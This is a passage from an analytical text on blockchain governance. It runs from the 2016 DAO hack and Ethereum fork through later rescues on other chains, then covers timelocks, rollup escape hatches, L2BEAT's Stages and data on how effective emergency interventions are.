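DAO Wiki's *Attack*, a page by the fund's community, estimates that the attacker made about 20 calls per transaction, because more would not have fit in a block. A second trick kept the tokens from being destroyed, so the attacker could reuse them in roughly 250 transactions from each of two addresses. In total, the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million.

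Programmers already knew about this kind of flaw. A blog post had described it on 9 June, and on 12 June a promoter of the fund announced that no DAO money was at risk. A split needed at least seven days' notice, so WithSecure (2016) infers that the attacker had started by 10 June, the day after the blog post. Daian notes that the fund's programmers had corrected the same pattern in a planned update, but token holders had to approve any change first. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) recalls that its writers had called for a moratorium on the fund, but The DAO had no guardian who could have imposed one.

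### A freeze that could be turned against the network

The attack began on 17 June. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, published the same day, Buterin (2016) explained that the attacker could not withdraw anything for about 27 days, because every child DAO first had to go through a creation period. He described a proposal to use that time for a soft fork, a change that makes some previously valid transactions invalid. Older software still accepts the resulting blocks, so only a majority of miners need to adopt the change. (Miners, who competed to add blocks by doing computation, then did the job that validators do on Ethereum today.) The new rule would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children, but Buterin stressed that it would not reverse any transactions.

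On 21 June more ether began to leave The DAO, as Motherboard's *The Biggest Hacker Whodunnit of the Summer* reported. Volunteers calling themselves Robin Hood used the attacker's method to move over 7 million ether into a child DAO, intending to return it later. The rescued ether was still at risk because the child DAOs ran the same faulty code.

Three days later, the developers of Geth, Ethereum's most widely used software, released a version that let miners vote on the soft fork. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) explained the method. Each block has a gas limit, which caps its computation, and miners can raise or lower the limit slightly with each block. The limit was then about 4.7 million. Miners who wanted the freeze would lower it, and miners who didn't update counted as opponents. If the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, expected around 30 June, every miner with the new version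 would enforce the freeze, including those who had voted against it.

On 28 June, Hacking Distributed (2016) showed how anyone could use the freeze to cripple Ethereum at almost no cost. Normally, the sender of a failed transaction still pays for the computation it used. Under the soft fork, miners would have to leave a forbidden transaction out of the block, so they could not collect its fee. An attacker could therefore write a transaction that made a million pointless calculations and then touched The DAO. Miners would do all the work before discovering the forbidden step, and would earn nothing. The attacker could also bring the transaction to the front of the queue by offering an enormous fee that he would never have to pay.

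Miners could not reliably filter out such transactions beforehand. A program can disguise the address it will call, or call it only after a certain block, and the only general way to find out what a program will do is to run it. People who had bet that the price of ether would fall would have had a motive to send them. Any system that simulates transactions and drops some without charging a fee, as Linea's sequencer does, has to guard against a similar attack.

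In *Security Alert*, Lange (2016) rated both the likelihood and severity of the problem as high. He added that nobody could take ether out of the child DAOs before 14 July, so there was no need to hurry. Miners quickly raised the gas limit above 4 million, and 30 June passed without a freeze.

The two remaining options were to do nothing or to carry out a hard fork, which changes the rules or balances in a way that older software rejects. Hacking Distributed estimated that investors would lose between 30% and 100% of their money if nothing was done. A hard fork would return nearly everything, and Hacking Distributed considered it technically the cleanest and most secure option.

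### Who decided

In *To fork or not to fork*, published on 15 July, Wilcke (2016) wrote that "no decision is the right one" and that the Ethereum Foundation could not decide alone whether to fork. Geth would include code for both forking and not forking, and a poll on the website Carbonvote would determine which option ran by default.

Carbonvote weighted votes by the amount of ether held. About 4.5 million ether took part, or 5.5% of the supply, and 87% of it was in favour, so supporters held less than 5% of all ether. A quarter of the votes in favour came from a single address. The poll closed about a day after Wilcke's announcement, and people who expected a refund could vote. Ethereum Classic's *Genesis* calls the vote "highly questionable", which is understandable, although opponents had the same chance to take part.

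The poll only set the software's default, which operators could override with a single option at startup. But many people keep the default, and miners had a further reason to follow it. Coins mined on a chain that most people have left may be worth very little, so each miner wants to be on the chain the others will choose. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, put the share of miners on the new chain at roughly 85%. That figure probably reflects what miners expected one another to do as well as what they thought was right.

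### What the fork changed

In the notation used earlier for Ethereum's computation, each block turns the old state S into a new state Y(S, T), where T is the set of transactions. Block 1,920,000 was an exception. Before running any transactions, the nodes applied an extra step M, so the new state was

S′ = Y(M(S), T)

M moved the ether from more than 100 listed accounts (The DAO, its children and their side accounts) to a refund contract named WithdrawDAO. It didn't create or destroy any ether, and it changed no other accounts. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the official description of the fork, calls this an "irregular state change" and explains that the rules for later transactions stayed the same.

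The DAO fork left the attacker's transactions in Ethereum's history but removed their effect on who could spend the ether. Fortune (2016) described the fork as a "full rollback" of the malicious transactions, and many later accounts do the same. A rollback would have restored the ledger as it was before 17 June and cancelled 33 days of everyone else's payments.

The refund contract was only a few lines long. Token holders handed in their tokens and received 1 ether for every 100. A trustee could withdraw the surplus, which the contract calculated as

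surplus = ether held + tokens handed in − all tokens

with 100 tokens counted as 1 ether. With round numbers, suppose the contract starts with 12 million ether and owes 11.5 million to token holders. The surplus is 0.5 million. After the holders have claimed 4.5 million, the contract has 7.5 million left, and the surplus is 7.5 + 4.5 − 11.5, which is still 0.5 million. The trustee could therefore never take ether that holders had yet to claim. He needed the surplus to settle complicated cases, such as investors who had bought late and paid a higher price. By the time Buterin announced the fork's completion, holders had already received about 4.5 million ether.

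### The case for and against the fork

Supporters of the fork could argue that the situation was exceptional. The thief had about 4% of all ether, which would have made him one of Ethereum's most powerful participants under its plan to let holders of ether secure the network. Hacking Distributed pointed out that The DAO's investors were among the earliest and most optimistic users of a new technology, and that their losses could have set it back badly. The thief had also not yet been able to sell any of the ether, so returning it didn't take it from an innocent buyer.

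Opponents of the fork replied that Ethereum had worked correctly and only The DAO had failed. Ethereum's website promised applications that "run exactly as programmed" without third-party interference. Some people thought the attacker had behaved badly but within the rules, because the code allowed what he did. Bruce Fenton, who had invested in the fund, told Motherboard that those who programmed "a bad contract" were the most to blame after the attacker. DAO Wiki quotes Patrick Murck, a lawyer at Harvard's Berkman Center, who compared the fork to a bailout. He asked whether Ethereum would fork every time a contract failed, or was doing so only because so many insiders had invested in this one.

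Murck's question is essentially Kydland and Prescott's, because investors who expect another rescue have less reason to check the next contract. Nobody could tell in July 2016 whether the fork would create that expectation, because it depended on what Ethereum did later.

### Living with two chains

Some miners kept mining the old chain, and exchanges began trading its coin as ETC, or Ethereum Classic. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, confirmed that everyone who owned ether before block 1,920,000 now owned the same amount on both chains. The Ethereum Foundation would put its resources into the new chain, which kept the name Ethereum and the symbol ETH.

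The Ethereum and Ethereum Classic chains both record the DAO theft, but they differ on who owned the ether afterwards. The Ethereum Classic declaration nevertheless describes the blockchain as "absolute truth".

Owning coins on both chains was risky because, at the time, a signed message did not specify which chain it was for. If Alice paid Bob 10 ETC, Bob could copy her message to the other chain and receive 10 of her ETH as well. This is called a replay attack. Buterin recommended a "splitter" contract, which sent the owner's ETH to one address and the ETC to another. A copied message would then fail because the account held no coins on the other chain. Ethereum Classic fixed the problem in January 2017, about six months after the split.

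The fork moved the ether that the Robin Hood group had rescued, but only on the new chain. On the old chain, Ethereum Classic, the group still controlled several million ETC that belonged to The DAO's investors. In August it sent 2.9 million ETC to the exchange Poloniex to sell for ETH, but Poloniex froze the rest after the group had converted 14%. The exchange returned the coins at the end of the month, and the group set up a refund contract on Ethereum Classic instead. Investors eventually had a refund on both chains, but they could not recover the attacker's share on the old one.

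### Ethereum has not done it again

In November 2017 Ethereum faced a case that looked easier than the DAO. Many companies kept ether in multisig wallets made by Parity, a company led by Ethereum co-founder Gavin Wood. The wallets forwarded their calls to one shared contract, and nobody had claimed ownership of it. A user claimed ownership and destroyed the contract. The wallets then forwarded every call to an empty address, so more than 500,000 ether could no longer be moved.

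A fork could have restored the missing code without moving any ether, so it would have been less intrusive than the DAO fork. It also would not have needed to happen before a thief could withdraw the funds. Parity's developers proposed such a repair in 2018, but a majority opposed it in an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, and Ethereum never adopted it.

The money could therefore have been recovered with a fairly simple repair, but the community refused. One reason may be that the loss was only about half a percent of all ether and did not threaten anyone else. Other holders gained very slightly, since unspendable ether makes the rest scarcer. The owners were also well connected, which made Murck's suspicion about insiders hard to dismiss. And by then a disputed fork had already split the network.

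In February 2025, hackers stole around $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit, about 30 times the dollar value of the DAO theft. They deceived Bybit's signers into approving a transaction that gave away control of a wallet. Several well-known people in the industry called for a rollback, but Ethereum's developers did not pursue one.

Finality gave operators one reason not to cancel the theft by going back to an earlier block. They would have had to abandon blocks that validators had finalized, along with everyone else's transactions since then. Finality does not rule out a fork like the one in 2016, which left the old blocks in place and changed balances from a later block onwards. The lack of a waiting period ruled out that kind of fork, because the hackers began to move the ether within hours.

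Suppose a hacker trades 10 ether stolen from Bybit for bitcoin from Dave, who doesn't know about the theft. A fork that returns the ether to Bybit would take it from Dave, and the hacker would keep the bitcoin. If Dave has deposited the ether in a lending pool, the other depositors bear the loss. Each further trade makes it harder to say whose balance the fork should reduce.

On Ethereum, the DAO fork has so far been a precedent for making irregular state changes, but not for using them to rescue funds. Developers do not object to the technique itself. *EIP-8253* (Brouwer, 2026), a draft proposal from May 2026, would use another irregular state change to correct a counter in a small class of old accounts. This would remove a technical inconsistency without transferring anyone's money.

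### Smaller networks rescue more readily

Three newer networks took or destroyed assets in 2025 without the holders' consent. The table compares them with Ethereum's decisions.

| Case | Amount at stake | Could the thief still move it? | What the network did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | About $50 million taken | No, because of the creation period | Hard fork after 33 days |
| Parity, 2017 | Over 500,000 ether locked | There was no thief, and nobody could move it | Nothing |
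| Bybit, 2025 | About $1.5 billion taken | Yes | Nothing |
| Sui, May 2025 | About $220 million taken | Not the $162 million that validators froze | Vote, then an upgrade to recover the frozen part |
| Flow, December 2025 | About $3.9 million extracted | Not while validators halted the network | Restrictions on 1,060 addresses and destruction of counterfeit tokens |
| Gnosis Chain, December 2025 | $9.4 million recovered | No, because of a freeze | Hard fork after about 30 days |

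After an attacker stole money from Cetus, an exchange on Sui, the validators' freeze gave the community time to vote on an upgrade that would take the money back. According to Elem and Talmon, 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the Sui Foundation abstained to remain neutral. The recovered funds went to a multisig wallet that needed four of six signatures, with keys held by Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec.

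This was a much broader mandate than Carbonvote's. But votes were still weighted by stake, and the validators had already made the urgent decision themselves by freezing the money. Holding a vote after a freeze makes "yes" the easier answer. If this vote had failed, the validators would have had to decide whether to give $162 million back to a thief.

An attacker created counterfeit tokens on Flow, and validators halted the network. Elem and Talmon report that Flow recovered without a rollback. It restricted 1,060 addresses, fewer than one in 10,000, and a council destroyed the counterfeit tokens within limits the validators had authorised.

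A rollback would have harmed people who had used a bridge since the attack, because Flow could restore its own records but not those of other chains. Suppose Erin had moved 1,000 tokens from Flow to another chain. Going back to an earlier block would return the tokens to her on Flow, but she would also keep the 1,000 on the other chain, leaving the bridge 1,000 tokens short. Frank, who moved tokens in the other direction, would lose them on Flow without getting them back on the chain they came from. This was a much smaller problem for Ethereum in 2016, when it was connected to few other chains.

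Counterfeit tokens are also easier to deal with than stolen ones, at least while the attacker still has them. Destroying them restores the correct supply, and nobody has to decide which of two people deserves the money.

Gnosis Chain followed the DAO model most closely. After the Balancer exploit of November 2025, a soft fork froze the attacker's proceeds on the chain, a measure Ethereum's miners had rejected in 2016. A hard fork in December 2025 recovered a reported $9.4 million.

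In January, after the fork, Gnosis co-founder Friederike Ernst listed factors the core team might consider before intervening again, including the type of exploit, how novel it was, whether anyone had audited the code, what its developers had promised about security, and how much of the chain's money was affected. Elem and Talmon urged Gnosis to set thresholds for these factors and publish them before the next incident. Published thresholds would partly answer Murck's objection, because investors could see roughly which failures the network would repair. They might also encourage investors to put money into contracts that qualify.

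### What the rescues have in common

Elem and Talmon calculate an average success rate of 87.8% for interventions by governance and 38.0% for those by keyholders. The governance figure comes from five cases, including the DAO fork, Sui and Gnosis Chain. In those three, the money was already trapped when the community decided what to do. As Elem and Talmon acknowledge, the figure therefore reflects how well governance recovers money more than how well it stops a theft. It also leaves out cases like Bybit, where the community never tried to intervene. A vote seems to work well once the thief cannot move the money, but there is little evidence that it works otherwise.

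The DAO's creation period delayed the thief by accident. On Sui and Gnosis Chain, validators had to create a similar delay on purpose, and Flow's validators did so by halting the whole network. A community that wants to decide such cases by vote therefore has to give some person or group the power to impose a freeze before anyone has voted.

The share of a network's currency at risk explains decisions to fork somewhat better than the size of the loss in dollars. Ethereum forked for The DAO, which held about a seventh of all ether, but not for the Bybit hack, which took $1.5 billion but only roughly a third of one percent of ether. Gnosis Chain forked over $9.4 million. Trapped money isn't enough to bring about a fork, since Ethereum didn't fork to release the funds of Parity's users. A network's age probably matters too. In 2016 Ethereum was a year old and its developers could reach most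 of the people who ran it, so it was more like Sui or Gnosis Chain today than like Ethereum today.

An older network also has more to lose from a split. In 2016, people who opposed the fork could stay on the old chain and keep everything they owned there. Today, many of them would own USDC, which might lose its value on the old chain. After a split, someone with 100 USDC would have 100 on each chain, but Circle, which issues USDC, has only one set of dollars in reserve and would have to choose which tokens to honour. The tokens on the other chain would become worthless, and so would any loans backed by them.

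## The case for guaranteed exit: timelocks, escape hatches and forced withdrawals

When an administrator replaces the code of a lending market, the new code controls the depositors' money. Depositors can't stay on the old version, as opponents of the DAO fork could. Supporters of guaranteed exit find this power tolerable if users can take their money out first. Users then don't have to trust the administrator or win a vote, but they must hear about the change in time to react and have a way to withdraw that the administrator cannot block.

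### Queue, wait, execute

A timelock provides the notice and the time. It is a contract with sole permission to change another contract, so the people who approve a change must make it through the timelock.

Suppose token holders vote to raise a withdrawal fee, and the timelock has a delay of seven days. Someone queues the change on Monday, which publishes it and blocks its execution until the following Monday. After that, an authorised account (on some timelocks, any account) can execute the change, but only as published. Whoever has the power to cancel can remove it from the queue until it is executed. Shortening the delay must also go through the timelock, since an attacker could otherwise set the delay to zero first.

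Users have less time than the delay suggests, because leaving takes time too. L2BEAT's *The Risk Rosette Framework*, published by a research group that tracks Ethereum rollups, defines the exit window as

exit window = upgrade delay − time needed to exit

If the upgrade delay is 7 days and a hostile operator can hold up a withdrawal for 1 day, users have 6 days to decide whether to withdraw. On Arbitrum One, one of the largest rollups, an ordinary upgrade waits 8 days on Arbitrum and 3 days on Ethereum. Users may need 1 day to force a transaction through, so L2BEAT puts the exit window at 10 days.

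This calculation leaves out the 6.4 days a user must wait to claim money on Ethereum after a withdrawal goes through on Arbitrum. But the same delay applies to the message that carries the upgrade to Ethereum, so the upgrade takes effect after 8 + 6.4 + 3 = 17.4 days. A user who asks to leave on day 10 can also claim the money on day 17.4 (10 + 1 + 6.4).

### Getting past the sequencer

On most rollups a single company runs the sequencer and could simply ignore withdrawals. Forced inclusion lets users submit them through Ethereum instead.

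Arbitrum's *Forced transactions* explains how a user can force a withdrawal. The user signs the withdrawal and sends it to a contract on Ethereum called the Delayed Inbox. The sequencer must process this inbox in order, so it cannot skip the user's message to process later ones. If the message is still waiting after 7,200 Ethereum blocks, or about 24 hours, anyone can call a function that moves it, along with every earlier message, into Arbitrum's official list of transactions. All of Arbitrum's nodes then process the withdrawal.

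If a sequencer keeps stalling, the maximum wait gets shorter. The contract keeps a buffer of up to 48 hours and deducts long delays from it. Once the buffer falls below 24 hours, the time left in it becomes the new maximum wait, with a minimum of 30 minutes. The buffer recovers by about one day for every 20 days without long delays.

Forced inclusion doesn't guarantee that a withdrawal succeeds. On Arbitrum, users have to set a maximum fee when they sign, and if the network's fees rise above it while they wait, the nodes drop the transaction. Forced inclusion can also hurt other users. The sequencer may have announced blocks that it hasn't yet posted to Ethereum. Forced messages go ahead of those blocks, so some payments that people thought had gone through may disappear.

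The chain's owner can also pause the inbox or limit it to approved senders. On Arbitrum One, doing either in an emergency requires the votes needed to control its security council.

On Optimism, a user submits a transaction with a single call to a contract on Ethereum, and the rollup's nodes read it from there and run it. According to Rollup Fortress, an online guide, this takes up to 12 hours. The guide describes the wait on ZKsync as indefinite because nothing enforces the request.

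Even 12 hours is too long for a borrower who needs to add collateral before a liquidation. A proposal on Arbitrum's forum to cut the wait from 24 hours to 4 pointed out that developers have to design for the worst case, so a protocol with an objection period must make it at least a day long. Forced inclusion therefore lets users leave a rollup, but not keep using it normally.

### When nobody reports the result

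Ethereum releases money withdrawn from a rollup only after an operator called the proposer reports the withdrawal by posting a state root, a short fingerprint of all the rollup's balances and data. If the proposer stops posting state roots, a user may force a withdrawal through and still receive nothing on Ethereum.

StarkEx, software for running exchanges, deters operators from blocking withdrawals by letting customers freeze the exchange. A customer can send a forced withdrawal request to the exchange's contract on Ethereum, and the operator has to carry it out within a set period. If the operator doesn't, the customer can have the contract freeze the exchange. Trading then stops, and all customers can withdraw what they owned according to the last accepted state root. Whoever governs the contract can lift the freeze only after 365 days. Freezes should be rare, because an operator would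 lose at least a year's business by ignoring one customer. But when one happens, the other customers lose the use of the exchange too.

The derivatives exchange dYdX used StarkEx for its third version. L2BEAT's *Stages update* gives it as an example of a system whose operators could not block withdrawals even by shutting down completely. But the exchange accepted only USDC, so Circle could still have prevented any customer from leaving.

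A freeze suits an exchange because its contract records what each customer owns. On a general-purpose rollup, however, other contracts hold much of the money. *A Practical Rollup Escape Hatch Design* (Figueira, Derka and colleagues, 2025) proposes an escape hatch for this case. It opens automatically if nobody has posted a valid state root for a set time. A user then proves her balance with a Merkle proof. The state root is the top of a tree of hashes, so she supplies the hashes that connect her account to the root, and the bridge checks that they produce it. If the tree has two branches at each step, 20 hashes are enough for about a million accounts. The bridge pays her and records that she has escaped, so she cannot claim twice.

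If Alice's money is in a lending pool or an exchange, the bridge also needs a "resolver", a contract that finds her share in that application's records. The proof can only use the last accepted state, so if Alice paid Bob after that state, she, not Bob, can withdraw the money. Once anyone has used the escape hatch, the rollup cannot restart without a hard fork, because its bridge holds less money than its records show.

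Gorzny, one of the designers, had earlier worked with other colleagues on a list of ideal properties for escape hatches, which Figueira and colleagues summarise. An escape hatch should open automatically under certain conditions, let users withdraw any kind of asset or data cheaply, be secure enough not to need a second escape hatch, and be replaceable by developers. These goals conflict to some extent. Each new resolver lets more users withdraw but adds code that might pay the wrong person, and if developers can replace the escape hatch, users need notice of that change as well.

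Figueira and colleagues also give L2BEAT's figures for December 2024:

| What fails | What users can do | Share of rollups |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencer | Submit transactions through Ethereum and have the nodes run them | 73% |
| Sequencer | Withdraw through Ethereum with a proof | 10% |
| Sequencer | Join a queue that the sequencer can stop, but only for everyone | 4% |
| Sequencer | Nothing | 12.5% |
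| Proposer | Post the state root themselves after a wait | 21% |
| Proposer | Use an escape hatch | 10% |
| Proposer | Wait for an approved proposer | 69% |

About 83% of rollups let users force a transaction or withdrawal past the sequencer, but only 31% let them leave if the proposer stopped. A year later, *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) found that the proposer could freeze withdrawals in about half of the projects it studied. The samples may differ, so the lower share isn't necessarily an improvement. In about 86% of projects, somebody could upgrade the contracts instantly, leaving users no time to exit first. Most reported incidents involved a sequencer that had stopped or failed to include transactions, which most rollups have prepared for.

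### L2BEAT's Stages

L2BEAT combines these properties into three grades. At Stage 0, a rollup posts its data and state roots to Ethereum and has a working proof system, but its operators may still control it. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* sets out the stricter grades, and its *Stage 1 update* has relaxed one of the requirements since April 2026.

| Requirement | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
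| Who can block withdrawals indefinitely, apart from bugs | At least 75% of the security council | Nobody, unless an upgrade lets them after users have had time to leave |
| Time to leave before an upgrade | 7 days, or none if the council makes the upgrade | 30 days, except for bugs that the code itself can detect |
| Security council | At least 8 members, 75% of whom must agree | May intervene at once only for bugs that the code itself can detect |
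| Minimum challenge period | 5 days | 7 days |

The challenge period applies to optimistic rollups, which accept a state root unless someone proves it false before the period ends. A seven-day period gives Ethereum's users six days to organise a fork if a majority of validators censors the proof, and one day to submit the proof. The five-day minimum no longer covers that attack. It allows for one day of delay by an attacker who bribes validators to leave the proof out, and four days of network failures. L2BEAT considers this reduced protection acceptable at Stage 1, where users already depend on a council that could change the contracts instantly.

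Raising a council's voting threshold makes it harder to misuse, but also lets fewer members block it from acting. OP Mainnet's foundation had kept the power to switch to state roots that only it could post or challenge, and a bug in the proof system in August 2024 showed why. If the foundation posted a false state root, 10 of 13 council members could reverse it. But L2BEAT pointed out that a dishonest foundation would have needed to bribe only four members to do nothing, and could then have taken all the money in the bridge after seven days. L2BEAT therefore requires that a few absent or corrupt members not be enough to trap users or let a theft through.

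In April 2026, five optimistic rollups were at Stage 1: Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet, Ink and Unichain. They held about $27.3 billion on 24 October 2026, or 88% of the value on all rollups, according to figures in L2BEAT's *Value Secured*. None of the five had reached Stage 2.

Base, the rollup of the exchange Coinbase, shows how little notice Stage 1 can involve. It is the largest rollup, with $14.9 billion, and L2BEAT's *Base Chain* lists its exit window as "None". Every upgrade needs approval from 8 of 11 council members and 3 of 6 signers at Coinbase. It can then take effect at once, because the seven-day rule does not apply when the council takes part. In June 2026 an upgrade took effect 43 minutes after Coinbase approved it. Any three of the 12 signers on another Coinbase multisig can pause withdrawals for about three months, but they cannot do so again until a higher authority lifts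 the pause.

Base's users are therefore well protected against an operator who disappears or ignores them, but have hardly any time to escape an upgrade they dislike. L2BEAT warns that the Stages do not measure safety from bugs, and that a team could easily launch a very unsafe Stage 2 rollup.

Some rollups reached Stage 1 by relying on their council for ordinary operations. On Starknet, 3 of the 12 council members could in principle take over if the usual operator stopped or censored users. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* questioned whether they could do so in time and proposed a "walkaway test", under which users must be able to leave even if the council disappears. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, a reply on Starknet's forum, argued that the test belongs in Stage 2 and that having several sequencers would help users more than a slow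 forced transaction. Several sequencers may help more in daily use, but users who leave because they distrust the council need an exit that works without it. Base passes the test even though it has no exit window.

### Leaving an organisation

Exit can also protect a minority in a vote. Moloch, a fund that began making grants to Ethereum developers in 2019, let members "ragequit" by exchanging their shares for a proportional part of the treasury. The fund waited for a grace period after each vote before paying out the grant. Members who had voted against the grant could leave then, but those who had voted for it had to stay until the fund had processed it.

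Suppose the fund holds 1,000 ether, has 100 shares and approves a grant of 300 ether. Heidi has 10 shares and thinks the grant is a waste. If she stays, her part of the fund falls from 100 ether to 70. If she quits, she takes her 100 ether, and the other members pay the whole grant. They then have 600 ether for 90 shares, or about 6.7 per share instead of 7. If members with half the shares had quit, the rest would have 4 per share.

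A majority that tries to loot such a fund may therefore end up taking mostly its own money. The DAO's split function had a similar purpose, but Moloch's mechanism was simpler because members took ether directly instead of moving it into a new fund. Moloch's version works best when the treasury holds money that the contract can divide immediately.

Lido has a different problem. Holders of its governance token, LDO, control the code that manages the deposits behind stETH, Lido's token for staked ether, but stETH holders have the most to lose. According to Blockworks' *Lido gears up for Dual Governance*, LDO holders voted in June 2025 on whether to give stETH holders a way to delay their decisions. Lido's *Governance Stack* now describes this system as part of Lido's governance.

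Under Lido's *Dual Governance*, an approved proposal normally waits three days, but stETH holders who object can extend the delay by locking their tokens in an escrow contract. Once they have locked 1% of all stETH, the delay lasts from 5 to 45 days, depending on how much they lock. If the delay grows linearly between 1% and 10%, locking 5.5% gives 25 days. At 10%, a "rage quit" begins once the delay ends, and LDO holders cannot carry out any proposal until everyone in the escrow has withdrawn. LDO holders can avoid this by cancelling the disputed proposal.

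Holders of StakeWise's osETH had no such veto when others decided how to use the power over their tokens. Lido's veto is also cheaper to use than MakerDAO's shutdown, which destroyed the tokens that people paid in. Holders can take their stETH out of the escrow until a rage quit begins. After that, according to Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance*, withdrawal claims placed in the escrow are locked for a further 60 to 180 days. The lock discourages frivolous use of the veto, but it also means that people who sell or withdraw without entering the escrow may get their money sooner.

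A low threshold also helps people who want to obstruct. Someone with 1% of stETH can delay a useful repair for at least five days. If the code that handles withdrawals breaks during a rage quit, the holders cannot leave and governance cannot fix it. According to *Dual Governance*, a research note on the system's settings, a tiebreaker committee can then step in, but only after a year.

### What cannot leave in time

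The notice a timelock gives doesn't help depositors whose money is out on loan. If depositors have put $100 million into a lending pool and borrowers have taken out $80 million, only $20 million can be withdrawn immediately. A rise in interest rates may persuade some borrowers to repay, but a timelock doesn't oblige them to. Announcing a disputed change therefore gives every depositor a reason to withdraw early, including those who don't object to it but fear that others do. Holders who have used stETH as collateral face a similar problem, because they can't lock it in Lido's escrow until they repay their loans.

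A rollup's own bridge is less prone to this kind of run, since it should hold one token for every token it has issued. People near the end of the queue lose nothing as long as they get out before the deadline. But on Base, this bridge accounts for only $2.7 billion of the $14.9 billion. Issuers created another $7.2 billion in tokens directly on Base, and the remaining $5 billion came through other bridges. On Arbitrum One, the rollup's own bridge accounts for about a third. Holders of the other tokens must rely on an issuer or another bridge, or find a buyer, and a buyer who has read the same announcement will probably offer less.

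Ethereum's capacity also limits how many users can leave in time. Suppose a withdrawal uses 300,000 units of gas, a block holds 60 million, and withdrawals can take up half of each block. Then 100 accounts can withdraw per block, or 720,000 a day. In six days, about 4.3 million accounts can get out. That is enough for many rollups, but not for one with ten million funded accounts, or for several rollups with the same fault. Users would also bid against one another for block space, raising fees. If a withdrawal costs $50, people with less than $50 on the rollup have no usable exit.

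### Who reads the queue

A delay protects users only if somebody studies the change and recognises the danger. Compound's faulty Proposal 62 was public throughout the vote and the timelock, and it passed with no votes against. Users had time to sell or withdraw, but nobody had noticed the fault.

Base changes its most important contracts about eight times a year, by L2BEAT's count. If it introduced a 30-day exit window, its users would have to assess a new upgrade roughly every six weeks. L2BEAT lists 61 changes in the October 2026 upgrade alone. Few depositors would read such a list, so in practice they rely on a few researchers to read it and warn them of problems. One competent researcher may be enough to protect everyone, but a false alarm can cause an unnecessary run.

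### Repairs that cannot wait

A timelock gives users time to leave, but it also gives attackers time to exploit a known bug. Compound's faulty reward code ran for nine days before a correction took effect. Queuing the fix publicly increases the risk because the fix can reveal the flaw. The Cosmos Hub's developers kept their patch's source code secret for fear of this.

Many rollups let a security council skip the delay on upgrades. Arbitrum One gives users a 10-day exit window, but L2BEAT warns that the council "can upgrade with no delay", as it did in April 2026 to freeze stolen funds. The window is therefore guaranteed only for ordinary upgrades, and users have to trust the council not to declare an emergency without good reason.

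Stage 2 is meant to limit this power to bugs that the code can detect. For example, if the proof system accepts two contradictory results, at least one must be wrong, and the council may act at once. But a flaw that produces only one false result would not trigger this exception.

Whether a rollup should restrict its council this much depends on how reliable its proof system is. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) warns against moving to Stage 2 too early, especially if the work distracts developers from making the proofs more secure. An illustrative calculation supports this warning. Suppose a council has eight members, six must agree to override the proof system, and each member has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that six or more are corrupt and can steal the money is about 0.002%. If the proof system fails, the honest members can repair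 it unless three or more members are corrupt, and the chance of that is 3.8%. Users are then safer with the council unless the proof system's chance of failure is below about 0.0024%, or one in 41,000.

The result changes substantially if the members can fail together. If there is an additional 1% chance that one government or a shared flaw in their wallets compromises the whole council, users are better off without the council once the proof system's chance of failure is below about 1%. The choice therefore depends heavily on how independent the members are, which outsiders can hardly measure.

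Buterin also suggests letting any single council member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks, so that the others have time to act when the proof system fails. This would let one honest member hold up a theft, but a dishonest member could use the same power to block everyone's withdrawals. If that happened just after someone had queued an unwanted upgrade, a 30-day exit window would still leave users about two weeks to withdraw, but a 7-day window could close before anyone could leave.

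## Whether emergency stops arrive in time

A security council that can skip a timelock still has to learn of an attack, agree on a response and sign it, and by then the attacker may have taken everything. Elem and Talmon, whose map of overrides appeared earlier, used records of 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 to try to measure how quickly people stop attacks and how much money this saves.

### What the study measured

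Elem and Talmon set aside the incidents that no override could have contained. Ten of these were collapses, such as those of the currency Terra and the exchange FTX, and together they account for $61.8 billion of the $78.8 billion lost. Another 94, including phishing and frauds by a project's own team, cost $7.4 billion. Elem and Talmon judged that intervention was possible in the remaining 601 incidents, which cost $9.6 billion. An emergency mechanism was used in 130 of them.

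For 52 of the 130, it was possible to verify who acted, when, and with what result. "Containment success" in the table is the share of the money at risk that the intervention saved, averaged over the cases.

| Who acted | Cases | Median time to contain | Containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated bodies | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Governance votes | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

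The slowest group to respond has by far the highest success rate, at 87.8%. That figure is a simple average of five cases: the DAO fork, the Gnosis fork and MakerDAO's response to the USDC crisis at 100% each, Sui at 73%, and VeChain's blocklist at 66%. In both forks and on Sui, the money was already trapped, and MakerDAO was responding to a fall in price, not a theft.

These figures measure response time from the first credible alert, not from the attack. When hackers stole $625 million from the Ronin bridge in March 2022, nobody detected the theft for six days. A guardian who paused the bridge five minutes after that alert would have counted as very fast, even though the money had been gone for six days.

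### How far to trust the success rates

Elem and Talmon chose the 52 best-documented cases rather than a random sample, and the documentation often comes from the project itself. A team that rescued most of its users' money has more reason to publish a detailed timeline than one that acted too late, so the success rates are probably too high.

Comparing the groups is also difficult because they faced different attacks. A council that mostly deals with slow leaks will look better than keyholders who face sudden thefts, even if both are equally competent. Nine cases is also a very small sample. Suppose success varies between cases with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is plausible if most stops save nearly everything or almost nothing. The 16-point gap between keyholders and delegated bodies then has a standard error of about 15 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

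Some of the apparent success also came from hackers changing their minds. Elem and Talmon list Poly Network, whose hacker returned $611 million in 2021, as an example of action by a delegated body. If that case is among their nine cases, it accounts for most of the $0.88 billion they say such bodies protected.

On the study's website, Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Executive Summary* instead puts the success rate of governance at 73.2% and its share of cases at 11.5%, which would be six of 52. The difference appears to come from a single case. The five percentages above add up to 439, and 439 divided by six is 73.2, so the sixth case must have saved nothing. According to the paper, two cases were moved out of the governance group because a guardian and a core team had made the decisions. The change is reasonable, but it shows that reclassifying one failure can raise the average by almost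 15 points.

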